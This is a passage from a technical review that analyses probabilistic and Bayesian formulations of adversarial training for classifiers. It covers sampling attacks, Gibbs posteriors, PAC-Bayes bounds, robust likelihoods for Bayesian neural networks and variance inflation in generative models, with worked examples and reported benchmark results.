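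This may be because they trained with γ = 1, which barely favours harmful perturbations when the input has hundreds of coordinates. In the earlier linear example with 784 weights, a tilt of 1 raised the loss by 0.01, whereas the worst case would have raised it by 3.92. On CIFAR-10, the algorithm as listed in the preprint also adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.35 to every pixel at each step, although the radius of the ball is only 0.063. Unless the gradients were very large, most perturbations had essentially random directions, so Abram was probably close to noise augmentation.

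The sampling attack hardly harmed any network, so resistance to it is weak evidence of robustness. For the CIFAR-10 tests, the preprint lists the attack's γ as 0.001, which would make it almost pure noise, while the journal version lists 1,000. Even with a large γ, the attack may be weak, because it follows the raw gradient of the loss, which is tiny when a network is confidently right, so the attack moves slowly. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so it still takes full-sized steps.

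### Sampling the parameters as well

Ye and Zhu's Bayesian Adversarial Learning, from 2018, makes both players random. As Arce and colleagues describe it, the learner draws parameters and the adversary draws a whole perturbed data set D̃, each in response to the other's latest draw:

Learner: p(θ | D̃) ∝ p(θ) exp(−ℓ(θ, D̃))

Adversary: p(D̃ | θ, D) ∝ exp(ℓ(θ, D̃) − α c(D̃, D))

D is the clean data set, c is the penalty for changing it, and α sets how heavily the adversary weighs that penalty. On its own, the learner's formula is an ordinary posterior, computed as if the perturbed data were real.

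Alternating between draws in this way is called Gibbs sampling, a standard method for joint distributions that are hard to sample directly. It works if both conditional distributions come from the same joint distribution, because each draw then leaves that joint distribution unchanged. Arce and colleagues prove that no joint distribution has these two formulas as its conditionals.

Suppose there were one. For the learner's formula to hold, the joint distribution would need the form

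p(θ, D̃ | D) = p(θ) exp(−ℓ(θ, D̃)) g(D̃, D)

where g may depend on the data sets but not on θ. Now fix θ and read off the adversary's distribution. It is proportional to exp(−ℓ) g, but the adversary's formula requires exp(+ℓ − αc). The two agree only if

g ∝ exp(2ℓ(θ, D̃) − α c(D̃, D))

This depends on θ through the loss, which contradicts the definition of g. The contradiction disappears only if the loss splits into a part that depends only on θ and a part that depends only on D̃. The θ part would then cancel when the adversary's distribution is normalised, but the adversary would attack every classifier in the same way.

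For example, suppose two parameter values, A and B, have equal prior probability, and two versions of the data, 1 and 2, have equal cost. Under A, the observed label has probability 0.9 in version 1 and 0.1 in version 2. Under B, these probabilities are swapped. A learner who sees version 1 draws A 90% of the time, so A and version 1 are positively associated under the learner's formula. An adversary who faces A draws version 2 90% of the time, so A and version 1 are negatively associated under the adversary's formula, and no single joint distribution can satisfy both formulas.

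The alternating procedure still runs. In this example, the parameter switches between A and B in 82% of rounds, a random version of the cycle in which a classifier and an adversary keep reversing each other's last move. In the long run each parameter value appears half the time, but the joint distribution depends on who moved last. A appears with version 1 in 45% of rounds when the pair is recorded after the learner's draw, and in 5% when it is recorded after the adversary's. Neither joint distribution is a posterior for the parameters and the hidden perturbations under one probability model.

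Reversing the sign in the adversary's formula would remove the contradiction. The joint distribution would then be proportional to p(θ) exp(−ℓ − αc), and the hidden perturbations would help to explain the labels. If the perturbations change only the inputs, this is the earlier model of random noise with a fixed density, so the model is consistent but no longer has an adversary. Arce and colleagues stress that their objection is formal and does not concern how well the method works in practice.

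### Pushing two distributions apart

A recent proposal starts from robustness to random noise instead of worst-case robustness. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, want to increase probabilistic robustness, the probability that a classifier is right when noise from a chosen distribution hits the input. Their method, abbreviated PAT, uses two distributions over images. The first, p_dis, is a Gaussian centred on the clean image. The second, p_vic, covers all possible images and favours those on which the classifier does badly:

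p_vic(x′) = exp(γ ℓ(x′)) / Z_vic

Here ℓ(x′) is the NLL of the original label at the image x′, and Z_vic is the constant that makes the density integrate to one. An adversarial example has to be both close to the original image and hard for the classifier. Zhang and colleagues therefore model the attacker's distribution, p_adv, as proportional to the product of p_dis and p_vic. Training should push p_dis and p_vic apart so that little probability remains where they overlap. They measure the separation by KL(p_dis ‖ p_vic) and propose to maximise

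KL(p_dis ‖ p_vic) − log Z_vic

The adversary drops out of this expression. By the definition of KL divergence,

KL(p_dis ‖ p_vic) = E_dis[log p_dis] − E_dis[log p_vic] = −H(p_dis) − γ E_dis[ℓ] + log Z_vic

where H(p_dis) is the entropy of the Gaussian and E_dis is an average over its noise. Subtracting log Z_vic leaves

KL(p_dis ‖ p_vic) − log Z_vic = −H(p_dis) − γ E_dis[ℓ]

The entropy does not depend on θ, so maximising the proposed objective is the same as minimising E_dis[ℓ], the average loss under Gaussian noise of fixed variance. This is noise augmentation, whose loss is an upper bound on an exact NLL but not an NLL itself.

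The same algebra simplifies their theorem on robustness. Let m be the smallest loss at which the classifier makes a mistake. Their lower bound on the probability of a correct answer reduces to

1 − E_dis[ℓ] / m

This is Markov's inequality, which implies that a non-negative quantity with a small average is rarely large. A classifier errs only if some wrong label is at least as probable as the right one, so the right label has probability at most ½ and m is at least log 2, about 0.69.

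For the three-weight logistic classifier, whose averaged loss was 0.144 under random moves of ±0.25, the bound guarantees a correct answer at least 79% of the time, while the true figure is 100%. For the pair of perturbations with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the averaged loss of 1.204 is too high for the bound to guarantee anything. Zhang and colleagues' abstract describes the KL expression itself as a lower bound on probabilistic robustness, but their theorem requires this rescaling. Without it, the entropy term alone can reach the thousands for an image.

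### How the attack cancels, and how it returns

Zhang and colleagues estimate the gradient of their objective with self-normalised importance sampling. They draw perturbed images from p_adv, which produces harmful perturbations too often, so they weight each draw in proportion to exp(−γℓ) and rescale the weights to sum to one. The weights exactly cancel the attacker's bias toward harmful perturbations. In the example with two perturbations and γ = 1, the attacker draws the harmful perturbation nine times as often as the harmless one, but each harmful draw gets one ninth the weight of a harmless draw.

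Their consistency theorem confirms the result in general. As the number of draws for an image grows, the estimated gradient converges to E_dis[∇ℓ], the gradient of noise augmentation. Adding Gaussian noise to the image would estimate the same quantity without any attack or weights.

The algorithm they run differs from this in two ways. To save computation, it draws only one perturbed image for each clean image and normalises the weights across the batch. Correct weights would then also need a factor for each image, E_dis[exp(γℓ)], which is hard to compute. Omitting this factor while keeping a large γ would push the weights of the hardest images almost to zero, so the algorithm replaces γ in the weights, but not in the attack, with a much smaller number β. They suggest β = 0.001.

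With β that small, the weights barely matter. An image with a loss of 10 gets 99% of the weight of an image with a loss of 0. The attacker's preference for harmful perturbations therefore survives. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues prove that for large batches the update converges to an average of

E[exp((γ − β)ℓ) ∇ℓ] / E[exp((γ − β)ℓ)]

over the training images, with slightly less weight on the most vulnerable ones. The expectations are over Gaussian noise. This is the gradient of the tilted loss with a tilt of γ − β. The theorem treats the Langevin sampler as exact, whereas the algorithm starts from a random image and takes a limited number of steps with clipped gradients.

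Setting β = γ for a single image gives noise augmentation, and setting β = 0 gives unweighted training on the attacker's samples. The robustness bound still holds for values in between, because the tilted loss is never smaller than the average loss, but it loosens as the tilt grows. The bound is therefore tightest for noise augmentation, whereas the practical algorithm is close to β = 0.

### A trade between noise and attack

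The experiments compare PAT with several forms of adversarial training. These are the results for ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Robustness to noise, scale 0.1 | Robustness to noise, scale 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 49.8% | 16.4% |
| PGD | 82.0% | 45.8% | 95.3% | 77.0% |
| TRADES | 79.6% | 48.8% | 94.3% | 77.3% |
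| PAT without weights | 83.0% | 32.2% | 94.9% | 79.8% |
| PAT | 82.4% | 32.5% | 95.5% | 80.6% |

Several figures under noise are higher than the clean accuracy, so they presumably count only images that the network classifies correctly without noise. PAT scored 3.6 percentage points higher than PGD training at the larger noise scale and only 0.3 points higher at the smaller one, but 13.3 points lower under attack.

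Zhang and colleagues attribute this trade to the weights, which they say keep the network from concentrating on extreme perturbations. But in their own ablation, accuracy under PGD was about the same without the weights, and most of the gain against noise remained. The main cause is more likely the switch from an attacker that searches for the highest loss to one that samples.

The weights had mixed effects in other tests at noise scale 0.2. They raised PAT's robustness to noise from 64.0% to 67.1% for a wider network on CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes, but made no difference for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Adding them to ordinary PGD training helped on CIFAR-100 but lowered ResNet-18's robustness on CIFAR-10 from 77.0% to 76.0%. The reported results include no measure of variation between training runs, so gaps of about a point could be chance.

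PAT's lead over existing methods is also sometimes narrower than the comparison with PGD suggests. On CIFAR-100 with the wider network, MART, a variant of adversarial training, reached 66.5% against noise, almost the same as PAT. Under PGD, MART reached 24.7% and PAT 17.3%. PAT classified more clean images correctly, 50.0% compared with MART's 42.6%.

The comparison leaves out plain Gaussian noise augmentation, which minimises the stated objective directly. In experiments by Robey and colleagues, a network trained with random noise kept only 1.1% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10. PAT's 32.5% comes from a different set-up, but the gap is large enough to suggest that much of PAT's resistance to PGD comes from the attack, which the derivation would have cancelled but the small β leaves in.

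## Putting the adversarial loss into a posterior over parameters

Adversarial training, Abram and PAT each return a single value of θ. A Bayesian would prefer a distribution over θ, so that predictions reflect uncertainty about the parameters. Ye and Zhu's alternating sampler produces such a distribution, but no joint probability model has both of the sampler's formulas as its conditionals. A simpler approach keeps the prior and replaces the negative log-likelihood in Bayes' theorem with the worst-case loss. This gives a distribution over θ even though the loss does not come from a likelihood.

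### The Gibbs posterior

Bayes' theorem has a second form, as an optimisation problem. Let L(θ) be the total loss on the training data. Among all distributions ρ over the parameters, look for the one that minimises

J(ρ) = E_ρ[L(θ)] + KL(ρ ‖ prior)

The slides *Optimization-centric Generalizations of Bayesian inference* point out that minimizing the expected loss alone would put all the probability on the best-fitting θ, while minimizing the KL divergence alone would leave the prior unchanged.

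To find the minimum, define

q(θ) = p(θ) exp(−L(θ)) / Z, where Z = ∫ p(θ) exp(−L(θ)) dθ

and p(θ) is the prior density. Solving this for L(θ) and substituting it into J gives

J(ρ) = KL(ρ ‖ q) − log Z

The divergence is zero only when ρ equals q, so q is the unique minimiser. If L is an NLL, q is the ordinary posterior and Z is the evidence. For any other loss, statisticians call q a Gibbs posterior.

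We can form a Gibbs posterior from the worst-case loss even though that loss fails the sum-to-one test over labels. The derivation never sums over labels and requires only that Z be positive and finite. For a classifier, Z is at most one because the worst-case loss is never negative.

Generalised Bayesian inference is designed to allow this flexibility. *An Optimization-centric View on Bayes' Rule* begins with the assumptions behind the ordinary posterior, which include a prior worth taking into account and a likelihood that is correct for some parameter value. Few users of neural networks would defend either assumption. The paper's generalisation lets the modeller choose the loss, the divergence from the prior and the set of distributions to search.

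The posterior also depends on the scale of the loss, which the modeller has to choose. Suppose two parameter values, A and B, are equally probable under the prior and have worst-case losses of 0.105 and 2.303. The Gibbs posterior gives A a probability of 90%. Halving the loss lowers this to 75%, and doubling it raises it to 99%. The rules of conditional probability fix the scale of an NLL, but no comparable rule fixes the scale of a worst-case loss, so the modeller has to set it by convention or tune it for some purpose, such as predicting held-out data.

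### Linear regression under attack

*Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression*, by Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues, works this out for a model simple enough to have formulas. The label y is θ·x plus Gaussian noise with variance σ², and the adversary may move x by up to ε in the L2 norm. That shifts the prediction by at most ε‖θ‖. With the residual r = y − θ·x, the worst perturbation pushes the prediction further from y, which gives

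worst-case loss = ½ log(2πσ²) + (|r| + ε‖θ‖)² / (2σ²)

For other generalised linear models, such as logistic or Poisson regression, the loss is convex in the score θ·x. The worst perturbation therefore moves the score to one end of the range it can reach, so checking both ends is enough.

Expanding the square separates the ordinary loss from the adversary's contribution:

(|r| + ε‖θ‖)² / (2σ²) = r²/(2σ²) + ε‖θ‖|r|/σ² + ε²‖θ‖²/(2σ²)

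Summed over n examples, the last term equals the penalty from a Gaussian prior with variance σ²/(nε²) on each weight. With σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, that variance is 1 for 100 examples and 0.01 for 10,000. A real prior doesn't depend on the number of examples, so its influence fades as they accumulate, whereas this penalty grows in proportion to n. The middle term can't come from a prior either, because it depends on the labels through the residuals. It is larger than the last term whenever the residual exceeds half of ε‖θ‖.

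Both terms grow with the sample, so more data does not remove their effect. For a single standard Gaussian input, a true weight of 1, σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the Gibbs posterior concentrates around 0.92 as the sample grows. With 10,000 examples its standard deviation is about 0.01, which leaves the true weight more than eight standard deviations from the centre. A weight of 0.92 is the best choice against this adversary, but the posterior's width does not measure uncertainty about the true weight. Rescaling the loss would change the width but not the centre.

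The missing probability also has a formula. The integral of exp(−loss) over all values of y is not one but

2Φ(−ε‖θ‖/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian. The adversary removes the central part of the bell curve, of width ε‖θ‖ on each side, and the two remaining tails slide together to meet at r = 0. When ε‖θ‖ = σ, the total is 0.32.

In an appendix, Sabanayagam and colleagues acknowledge that one could normalise the worst-case density to get a true likelihood and ordinary Bayesian inference. They leave this for future work because the resulting loss is harder to handle. For this particular model the normaliser is simple, since it depends on θ but not on x, and the effect of including it is easy to check. Hold a residual fixed and let ‖θ‖ grow a little. The normalised density at that residual rises if |r| is below a threshold and falls if it is above:

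| ε‖θ‖/σ | Total before normalising | Threshold for the residual |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80σ |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.64σ |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.53σ |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.37σ |

Normalising therefore favours sensitivity on well-fitted examples, as it did for classifiers. The threshold at zero sensitivity is 0.80σ, which is also the average size of a Gaussian residual with standard deviation σ. So for a well-specified model with small weights, the reward and the penalty cancel to first order, which removes almost all of the pressure towards robustness that motivated the worst-case loss.

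### A guarantee that needs no likelihood

A Gibbs posterior loses the guarantees that come with a likelihood, but PAC-Bayes theory supplies a different one. A PAC-Bayes theorem bounds the average loss on new data when θ comes from a distribution ρ that may depend on the training set. In the version that Sabanayagam and colleagues use, the following holds for all ρ at once, with probability at least 1 − β over the draw of n training examples:

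E_ρ[R] ≤ E_ρ[L]/n + KL(ρ ‖ prior)/n + log(1/β)/n + s²/(2(1 − c))

R is the expected loss of θ on a new example. The constants s² and c measure how variable the loss is, and the theorem requires c < 1. The first two terms on the right sum to J(ρ)/n, and the others do not involve ρ, so the Gibbs posterior minimizes the bound. That is a reason to use it even if exp(−loss) is not a probability.

How informative the bound is depends on its last term, which does not shrink as n grows. For the worst-case loss it equals

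[1 + c(d − 1) + σₓ²‖θ*‖²/σ²] / (1 − c)

where d is the number of inputs, σₓ² their mean squared length and θ* the true parameter vector. This is always at least 1. In their synthetic experiment d is 5, σ² is 1/9, ‖θ*‖² is 0.5 and the prior variance is 0.01. If σₓ² is 1 and ε is 0.1, the term comes to 7.6, while the true parameters have an expected worst-case loss of about 0.5. The term also contains the length of θ*, which nobody knows for real data, and it assumes that the linear model is correct. Sabanayagam and colleagues grant that the bounds may look conservative and stress that they are the first of their kind.

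They derive a bound for the ordinary posterior under attack as well. It includes the term

dε²v / (σ² − 2nε²v)

where v is the prior variance. As n grows, the denominator reaches zero and the bound fails. With the values above, this happens at 556 examples. The bound for the Gibbs posterior has no such term if the attack at test time has the same radius as in training, but a similar one appears if the test radius is larger.

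The experiments use seven standard regression data sets, with ε = 0.1 in training and testing. These are the average losses on test data for four of them, with a prior variance of 1/d:

| Data set | Clean, ordinary posterior | Clean, Gibbs posterior | Attacked, ordinary posterior | Attacked, Gibbs posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 1.159 | 1.173 | 1.254 | 1.218 |
| California Housing | 1.119 | 1.127 | 1.191 | 1.177 |
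| Auto MPG | 1.023 | 1.023 | 1.055 | 1.047 |
| Air Foil | 1.166 | 1.169 | 1.219 | 1.218 |

The Gibbs posterior had a lower loss under attack than the ordinary posterior on all seven data sets, by 0.002 to 0.036. The largest gain was on Abalone, but lowering the prior variance from 0.1 to 0.01 achieved most of it with the ordinary posterior, reducing the loss under attack from 1.254 to 1.222. The tighter prior helps because an attack changes the predictions less when the weights are smaller. On California Housing, it achieved only about a third of the gain. With the tighter prior, the Gibbs posterior was slightly worse than the ordinary one under attack on Air Foil and Auto MPG, although the paper describes it as consistently more robust.

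### A robust likelihood for neural networks

An earlier proposal for Bayesian neural networks (BNNs) does claim to have a likelihood. Wicker, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, let the radius of the attack be random, with a distribution that the modeller chooses. For each radius, they take the lowest probability that the network gives to the observed label anywhere in the ball, and then they average over the radius. In their experiments the radius is zero with probability λ = 0.25 and a fixed ε otherwise, so the "robust likelihood" is

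λ p(y | x, θ) + (1 − λ) min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of p(y | x + δ, θ)

They write that this "defines a marginal probability, and hence is a well defined probability". Averaging over a random radius would preserve normalisation if the probabilities summed to one at each radius, but worst-case probabilities do not. For the logistic classifier with a margin of 2 and an attack that can lower it by 1, mixing the clean and worst-case probabilities gives 0.769 for the observed label and 0.065 for the other, which sum to 0.834. The resulting distribution over weights is therefore a Gibbs posterior. Their regression version has the same flaw, and for a linear model it reproduces the worst-case loss above, with ε replaced by the average radius.

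Mixing the probabilities before taking the logarithm also limits how much the attack can raise the loss. The robust likelihood is at least λ times the clean probability, so the attack can add at most log(1/λ), or 1.39, to the clean NLL. Suppose the attack can lower the margin from 2 to −2. The worst-case probability of the observed label is then 0.119, which gives a loss of 2.13, whereas the robust likelihood gives a loss of 1.17. The attacked input receives only 29% of the weight in the gradient, although the attack has probability 75%.

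Wicker and colleagues' practical gains came mainly from how they computed the minimum. PGD can underestimate the harm, so they used interval bound propagation (IBP), which can overestimate it instead. IBP starts from the range of values each pixel can take and computes, layer by layer, a range that must contain each unit's output. It then combines the lowest possible score for the true class with the highest possible scores for the others. This gives a lower bound on the true label's probability under any attack within the ball.

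IBP takes little compute because it ignores how units vary together. Suppose two hidden units both equal an input that ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, and the output is their difference. The true output is always zero, but the IBP bounds are −0.2 and 0.2. This excess width builds up over layers, and training on the IBP bound pushes the weights towards values that keep it small.

To certify a BNN, Wicker and colleagues draw a set of networks from the posterior, compute IBP bounds for each, and average the bounds. If the true class's average lower bound exceeds every other class's average upper bound, no perturbation in the ball can change the prediction. The certificate applies only to that set of networks, and drawing new networks for each prediction would require an additional statistical argument.

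On MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, they trained BNNs with one hidden layer and an L∞ radius of 0.1. Networks trained with the ordinary likelihood had a certified accuracy of 0%. Replacing the minimum with a PGD search raised accuracy under PGD to around 80%, but certified accuracy stayed at 0%. Using IBP instead raised certified accuracy to 75% for the best of five methods of approximating the posterior. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy reached 50% at a radius of 1/255, one eighth of the usual benchmark radius, for small networks whose clean accuracy was around 60%. These were the first useful certificates for BNNs, though they are now mainly of historical interest. Since the PGD and IBP versions used the same robust likelihood, the likelihood alone cannot explain the difference between them.

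A certified accuracy of 0% can result from loose bounds, even when some images have no successful attack. When Wicker and colleagues switched from IBP to a tighter but slower method, they got noticeably better certificates for PGD-trained networks on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images.

### One attack for every network, or one for each

Liu and colleagues had already combined adversarial training with a distribution over weights in Adv-BNN (2018). As Wicker and colleagues describe it, the method uses PGD to find the perturbations and fits a Gaussian distribution to the weights by variational inference, which means minimising J over a restricted family. They object that the method does not carry over directly to other ways of approximating a posterior, and that networks trained against PGD may fail against other attacks. Doan, Shi and Ranasinghe (2022) warn in *Bayesian Learning with Information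 Gain Provably Bounds Risk for a Robust Adversarial Defense* that the posterior of an adversarially trained BNN can have several peaks, and that the approximation may collapse onto one of them.

In a Gibbs posterior, L(θ) contains the worst perturbation for each θ separately, as if the attacker saw which network had been drawn. Someone attacking a deployed BNN normally has to choose one perturbation against the average of many networks. Suppose the posterior contains two equally likely networks. Under one perturbation they give the true label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and under another the values are swapped. Attacking each network separately gives an average loss of 2.30. With a single perturbation for both, the average loss is 1.20, and the averaged prediction gives the true label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. The Gibbs posterior and its PAC-Bayes bound therefore assume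 a stronger attacker than a deployed BNN is likely to face, which makes the bound safe to apply but looser.

### Random attacks and a variational posterior

The training-time defence of Arce and colleagues keeps a distribution over θ and also makes the attack random. Their target is the posterior built from the marginalised likelihood r(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ). To approximate it, they minimise

E_ρ[Σᵢ −log r(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)] + KL(ρ ‖ prior)

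over distributions ρ that give each weight an independent Gaussian. Since the logarithm of an average is awkward to estimate from samples, they replace −log r with the average NLL over the channel, which is larger by Jensen's inequality. The objective then has the form of J(ρ). If ρ were unrestricted, the minimiser would be the Gibbs posterior for the averaged loss, as they prove. The networks they train approximate that distribution and not the posterior they started from. If the channel always returns the worst perturbation, the two losses coincide, and the minimiser is the posterior of Sabanayagam and colleagues.

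Each training step draws a set of weights from ρ, attacks the images using those weights and adds Gaussian noise to the result. The algorithm then adjusts the means and variances of ρ to reduce the loss on the perturbed images plus the divergence from the prior. In their timings, a training step took about twice as long as an ordinary one, and prediction took no extra time. Their test-time defence raised the time per image from 1.6 milliseconds to about 2.5 seconds.

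#### Smoothness penalties

A Gibbs posterior can include penalties as well as losses. Arce and colleagues multiply it by exp(−Ω(θ, D)), where Ω is large if predictions change sharply near the training inputs. Two popular variants of adversarial training are MAP estimates of this generalised posterior, each with a different Ω. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) uses λ times the squared distance between the network's raw scores on the clean and attacked versions of each image. TRADES uses β times the KL divergence between the predicted distributions for the two versions.

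The three-weight logistic classifier shows how the ALP and TRADES penalties differ. At ε = 0.25 in the L∞ norm, the attack lowers its score from 2 to 1.125. Before multiplying by λ or β, the ALP penalty on the single score is 0.875² ≈ 0.77 and the TRADES penalty is 0.050. For an example with a margin of 10, the ALP penalty is still 0.77, but the TRADES penalty is about 0.00002. For any linear classifier, ALP adds λn(ε‖w‖∗)² over the training set. With an L2 ball, this is weight decay whose strength grows with the number of examples, like the last term in the regression formula.

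Arce and colleagues add both penalties to the worst-case loss. TRADES usually adds its penalty to the clean NLL instead, and its attack doesn't use the label, so a channel that leaves the input unchanged matches it better. Someone who accepts an input-dependent prior could read this usual form of TRADES, like virtual adversarial training, as a MAP estimate with a valid likelihood. ALP's attack uses the label, which generally rules out that reading.

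#### What the experiments compare

The deterministic and noisy one-step attacks compared earlier were two of several channels that Arce and colleagues tried on MNIST, using a BNN with two small convolutional layers. The table gives results under the same 50-step PGD attack with L2 radius 2:

| Training channel | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | NLL under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96% | 6% | 16.3 |
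| Half clean, half one-step attack | 87% | 14% | 14.9 |
| One-step attack plus noise | 84% | 58% | 5.6 |
| Half clean, half one-step attack plus noise | 96% | 67% | 3.6 |
| Mixture of three one-step attacks, clean images and noise | 97% | 70% | 2.9 |
| Half clean, half learned attack | 96% | 60% | 4.6 |

The second row is their adversarial training baseline. In the last row, a second neural network learns to generate random perturbations, so the modeller doesn't have to specify an attack. Including clean images in training mattered a good deal for this channel, since a network trained only on the learned attacks was 59% accurate on clean images.

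One-step training alone does not explain the baseline's 14% accuracy, because a baseline trained on multi-step PGD in the supplement reached only 15% at radius 2. That second baseline still had 77% accuracy at a radius of about 1, so it lost most of its accuracy between those two radii. Both baselines are small BNNs, so they provide little evidence about how well adversarial training works for a conventional network.

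The comparison also does not show why the random channels helped. Arce and colleagues credit the explicit modelling of uncertainty about the attacker. But their random channels add Gaussian noise to the images, and training on such noise is itself a known defence against small L2 perturbations, which randomised smoothing relies on. The experiments do not include a network trained on noise without any attack, which would separate the two explanations.

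Differences among the random channels are too small to interpret. The standard deviations reported with the main results describe variation between three test sets. In a separate experiment with the mixture channel and one sample per image, accuracy under PGD averaged 67% with a standard deviation of 27 points. Assigning equal probability to all ten digits gives an NLL of 2.30, which is better than any network in the table achieved under attack, so the networks were often confident when they were wrong.

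On CIFAR-10, under PGD at an L2 radius of 2, the mixture channel scored 79%, adversarial training 73% and an undefended network 44%. Undefended networks usually drop to nearly zero under PGD, as one did in Zhang and colleagues' experiments with a different norm, so this attack was probably weak. With the larger ResNet-18, the mixture channel reached 53% under PGD and the learned attack 58%. The adversarial training baseline never exceeded about 40% accuracy even on clean images, and Arce and colleagues describe it as unstable in that set-up. Its 5% under attack is therefore evidence of failed training more than of a flaw in the method.

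### Bayesian inference as a game

The constructions above put an adversary into a posterior, but *Adversarial Interpretation of Bayesian Inference* (Husain and Knoblauch, 2022) showed that ordinary Bayesian inference already contains one. That adversary changes the loss function rather than the inputs.

Their result comes from the dual of the optimisation problem for J(ρ), a second problem with the same optimal value. For any function h(θ), a standard inequality gives

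KL(ρ ‖ prior) ≥ E_ρ[h] − log E_prior[exp(h)]

with equality when h equals log(ρ/prior) up to a constant. Replacing the divergence in J(ρ) with the maximum of the right-hand side turns inference into a game:

min over ρ, max over h of { E_ρ[L + h] − log E_prior[exp(h)] }

The learner picks a distribution over parameters, and the adversary adds h(θ) to the loss of each parameter value. The last term penalizes the adversary for raising the loss, and the penalty is larger for parameter values that are more probable under the prior. The adversary can therefore easily raise the loss of a learner whose distribution is far from the prior.

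If parameter values A and B have equal prior probabilities and losses of 0.105 and 2.303, their posterior probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The adversary's best response raises the loss of A by log(0.9/0.5) = 0.588 and lowers that of B by 1.609. Both losses are then 0.693, so the learner can't gain by shifting probability from one value to the other. The adversary's penalty is zero here, so the value of the game is also 0.693, which is minus the log of the evidence.

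The same structure appears in *Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization* (2026), where a decision-maker pays an information cost for letting actions depend on a stimulus. The adversary's best change to the loss is the gradient of that cost, converted into units of loss. In the game above, the gradient of the KL divergence with respect to ρ is log(ρ/prior) plus a constant, which matches the optimal h. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) uses a third kind of adversary, training a network against the worst small change to its weights. In *SAM as an Optimal Relaxation of Bayes*, Möllenhoff and Khan derive SAM as a relaxation of the Bayesian objective.

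Husain and Knoblauch conclude that Bayes-like procedures are adversarially robust. That may seem to contradict Feng et al. (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, who found ordinary BNNs highly susceptible to attacks on their inputs. The two results are compatible because the duality limits the damage only in proportion to the adversary's cost. For the ordinary posterior q and any h,

E_q[L + h] ≤ −log Z + log E_prior[exp(h)]

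This formula covers an attack on the inputs if h(θ) is the increase in total loss that the attack causes. In the linear regression, that increase is at least nε²‖θ‖²/(2σ²). Under a Gaussian prior with variance v on each weight, the expectation of exp(h) is infinite once n reaches σ²/(ε²v). With σ² = 1/9, v = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, this happens by 1,112 examples at the latest. The duality then gives no finite bound on how much an input attack can raise the ordinary posterior's loss.

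## Adversarial training as estimation of the distribution of inputs

The likelihoods so far have been probabilities of labels given the inputs. Another group of papers also models the inputs, and some of them argue that adversarial training estimates the inputs' distribution. Fitting a Gaussian shows how an adversary changes such an estimate.

### Fitting a Gaussian under attack

Suppose x is a single number drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and a modeller fits a Gaussian with mean μ and variance s². Before the modeller computes the NLL, an adversary may move each point by up to ε. A point's likelihood falls with its distance from μ, so the adversary pushes every point outwards:

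worst-case loss = ½ log(2πs²) + (|x − μ| + ε)² / (2s²)

By symmetry, the best μ is still 0. The best s² is the average squared size of the moved points:

s² = E[(|x| + ε)²] = 1 + 2ε E|x| + ε²

For a standard Gaussian, E|x| is 0.80, so with ε = 0.5 the estimate is 2.05. This calculation assumes unlimited data, so a larger sample would not bring the estimate closer to 1.

| Fitted variance | NLL on clean points | NLL under attack |
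|---|---|---|
| 1 (true value) | 1.42 | 1.94 |
| 2.05 (robust estimate) | 1.52 | 1.78 |

As with labels, exp(−worst-case loss) is not a probability density. Its integral over x is 0.73 at the robust estimate. If the modeller divides by this integral before fitting, the fitted density has a variance of 1.01, so here too normalising removes almost all of the adversary's effect.

*Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models* (Pope, Balaji and Feizi, 2019) derives the variance inflation for n independent coordinates with equal variance under an L2 attack. With the radius fixed at half a standard deviation, the inflation shrinks as n grows, because the adversary has to spread a perturbation of fixed size over more coordinates. For the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image, each variance rises by only 1.8%.

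Pope and colleagues also state that each round of adversarial training multiplies the variance by the same factor, which would give 4.19 after two rounds in the one-dimensional example. That seems to describe a procedure that attacks data from the previous round's fit. If the adversary attacks the original sample in every round, as the min-max objective requires, the estimate stays at 2.05.

### Two classes and a fragile feature

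*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* extended the idea to classification in 2019. In its model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and x is Gaussian with mean yμ and covariance Σ. The modeller fits μ and Σ by minimising −log p(x | y) under an L2 attack on x. To get a formula, the paper relaxes the attack so that ε² limits only the average squared size of the perturbation, and the adversary stretches each coordinate's deviation from the mean by a fixed factor.

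The robust fit recovers the true mean but inflates the covariance. When the coordinates are independent, each true standard deviation σ becomes

σ/2 + √(σ²/4 + 1/λ)

where λ depends on the adversary's budget. In the one-dimensional example this gives a variance of 2.25 instead of 2.05, because the relaxed adversary can move outlying points further. The paper shows that the difference between the two attacks disappears in high dimensions.

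The formula adds most to the coordinates that vary least. Suppose one feature has mean ±1 and variance 1, and another has mean ±0.2 and variance 0.01. The second feature predicts the label very well, but an adversary with ε = 0.25 can reverse its sign. The fitted classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its fitted variance:

| Fit | Variances | Weights | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
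|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 1, 0.01 | 1, 20 | 98.7% | 50% |
| Robust | 1.16, 0.115 | 0.87, 1.75 | 91.6% | 79.5% |

The robust fit describes the data less well but defends better against attack. The paper suggests viewing robust optimisation as enforcing a prior over the features a classifier learns. As in linear regression, though, the adversary's influence does not fade with more data, unlike that of a real prior.

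### Flow-based models

Pope and colleagues tested the idea on images with GLOW, a flow-based model. Such a model turns Gaussian noise into images through an invertible network, which gives an exact formula for the density of any image. They used PGD to lower the likelihood of CIFAR-10 test images and measured the NLL in bits per pixel value:

| L∞ radius | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Half clean, half attacked |
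|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
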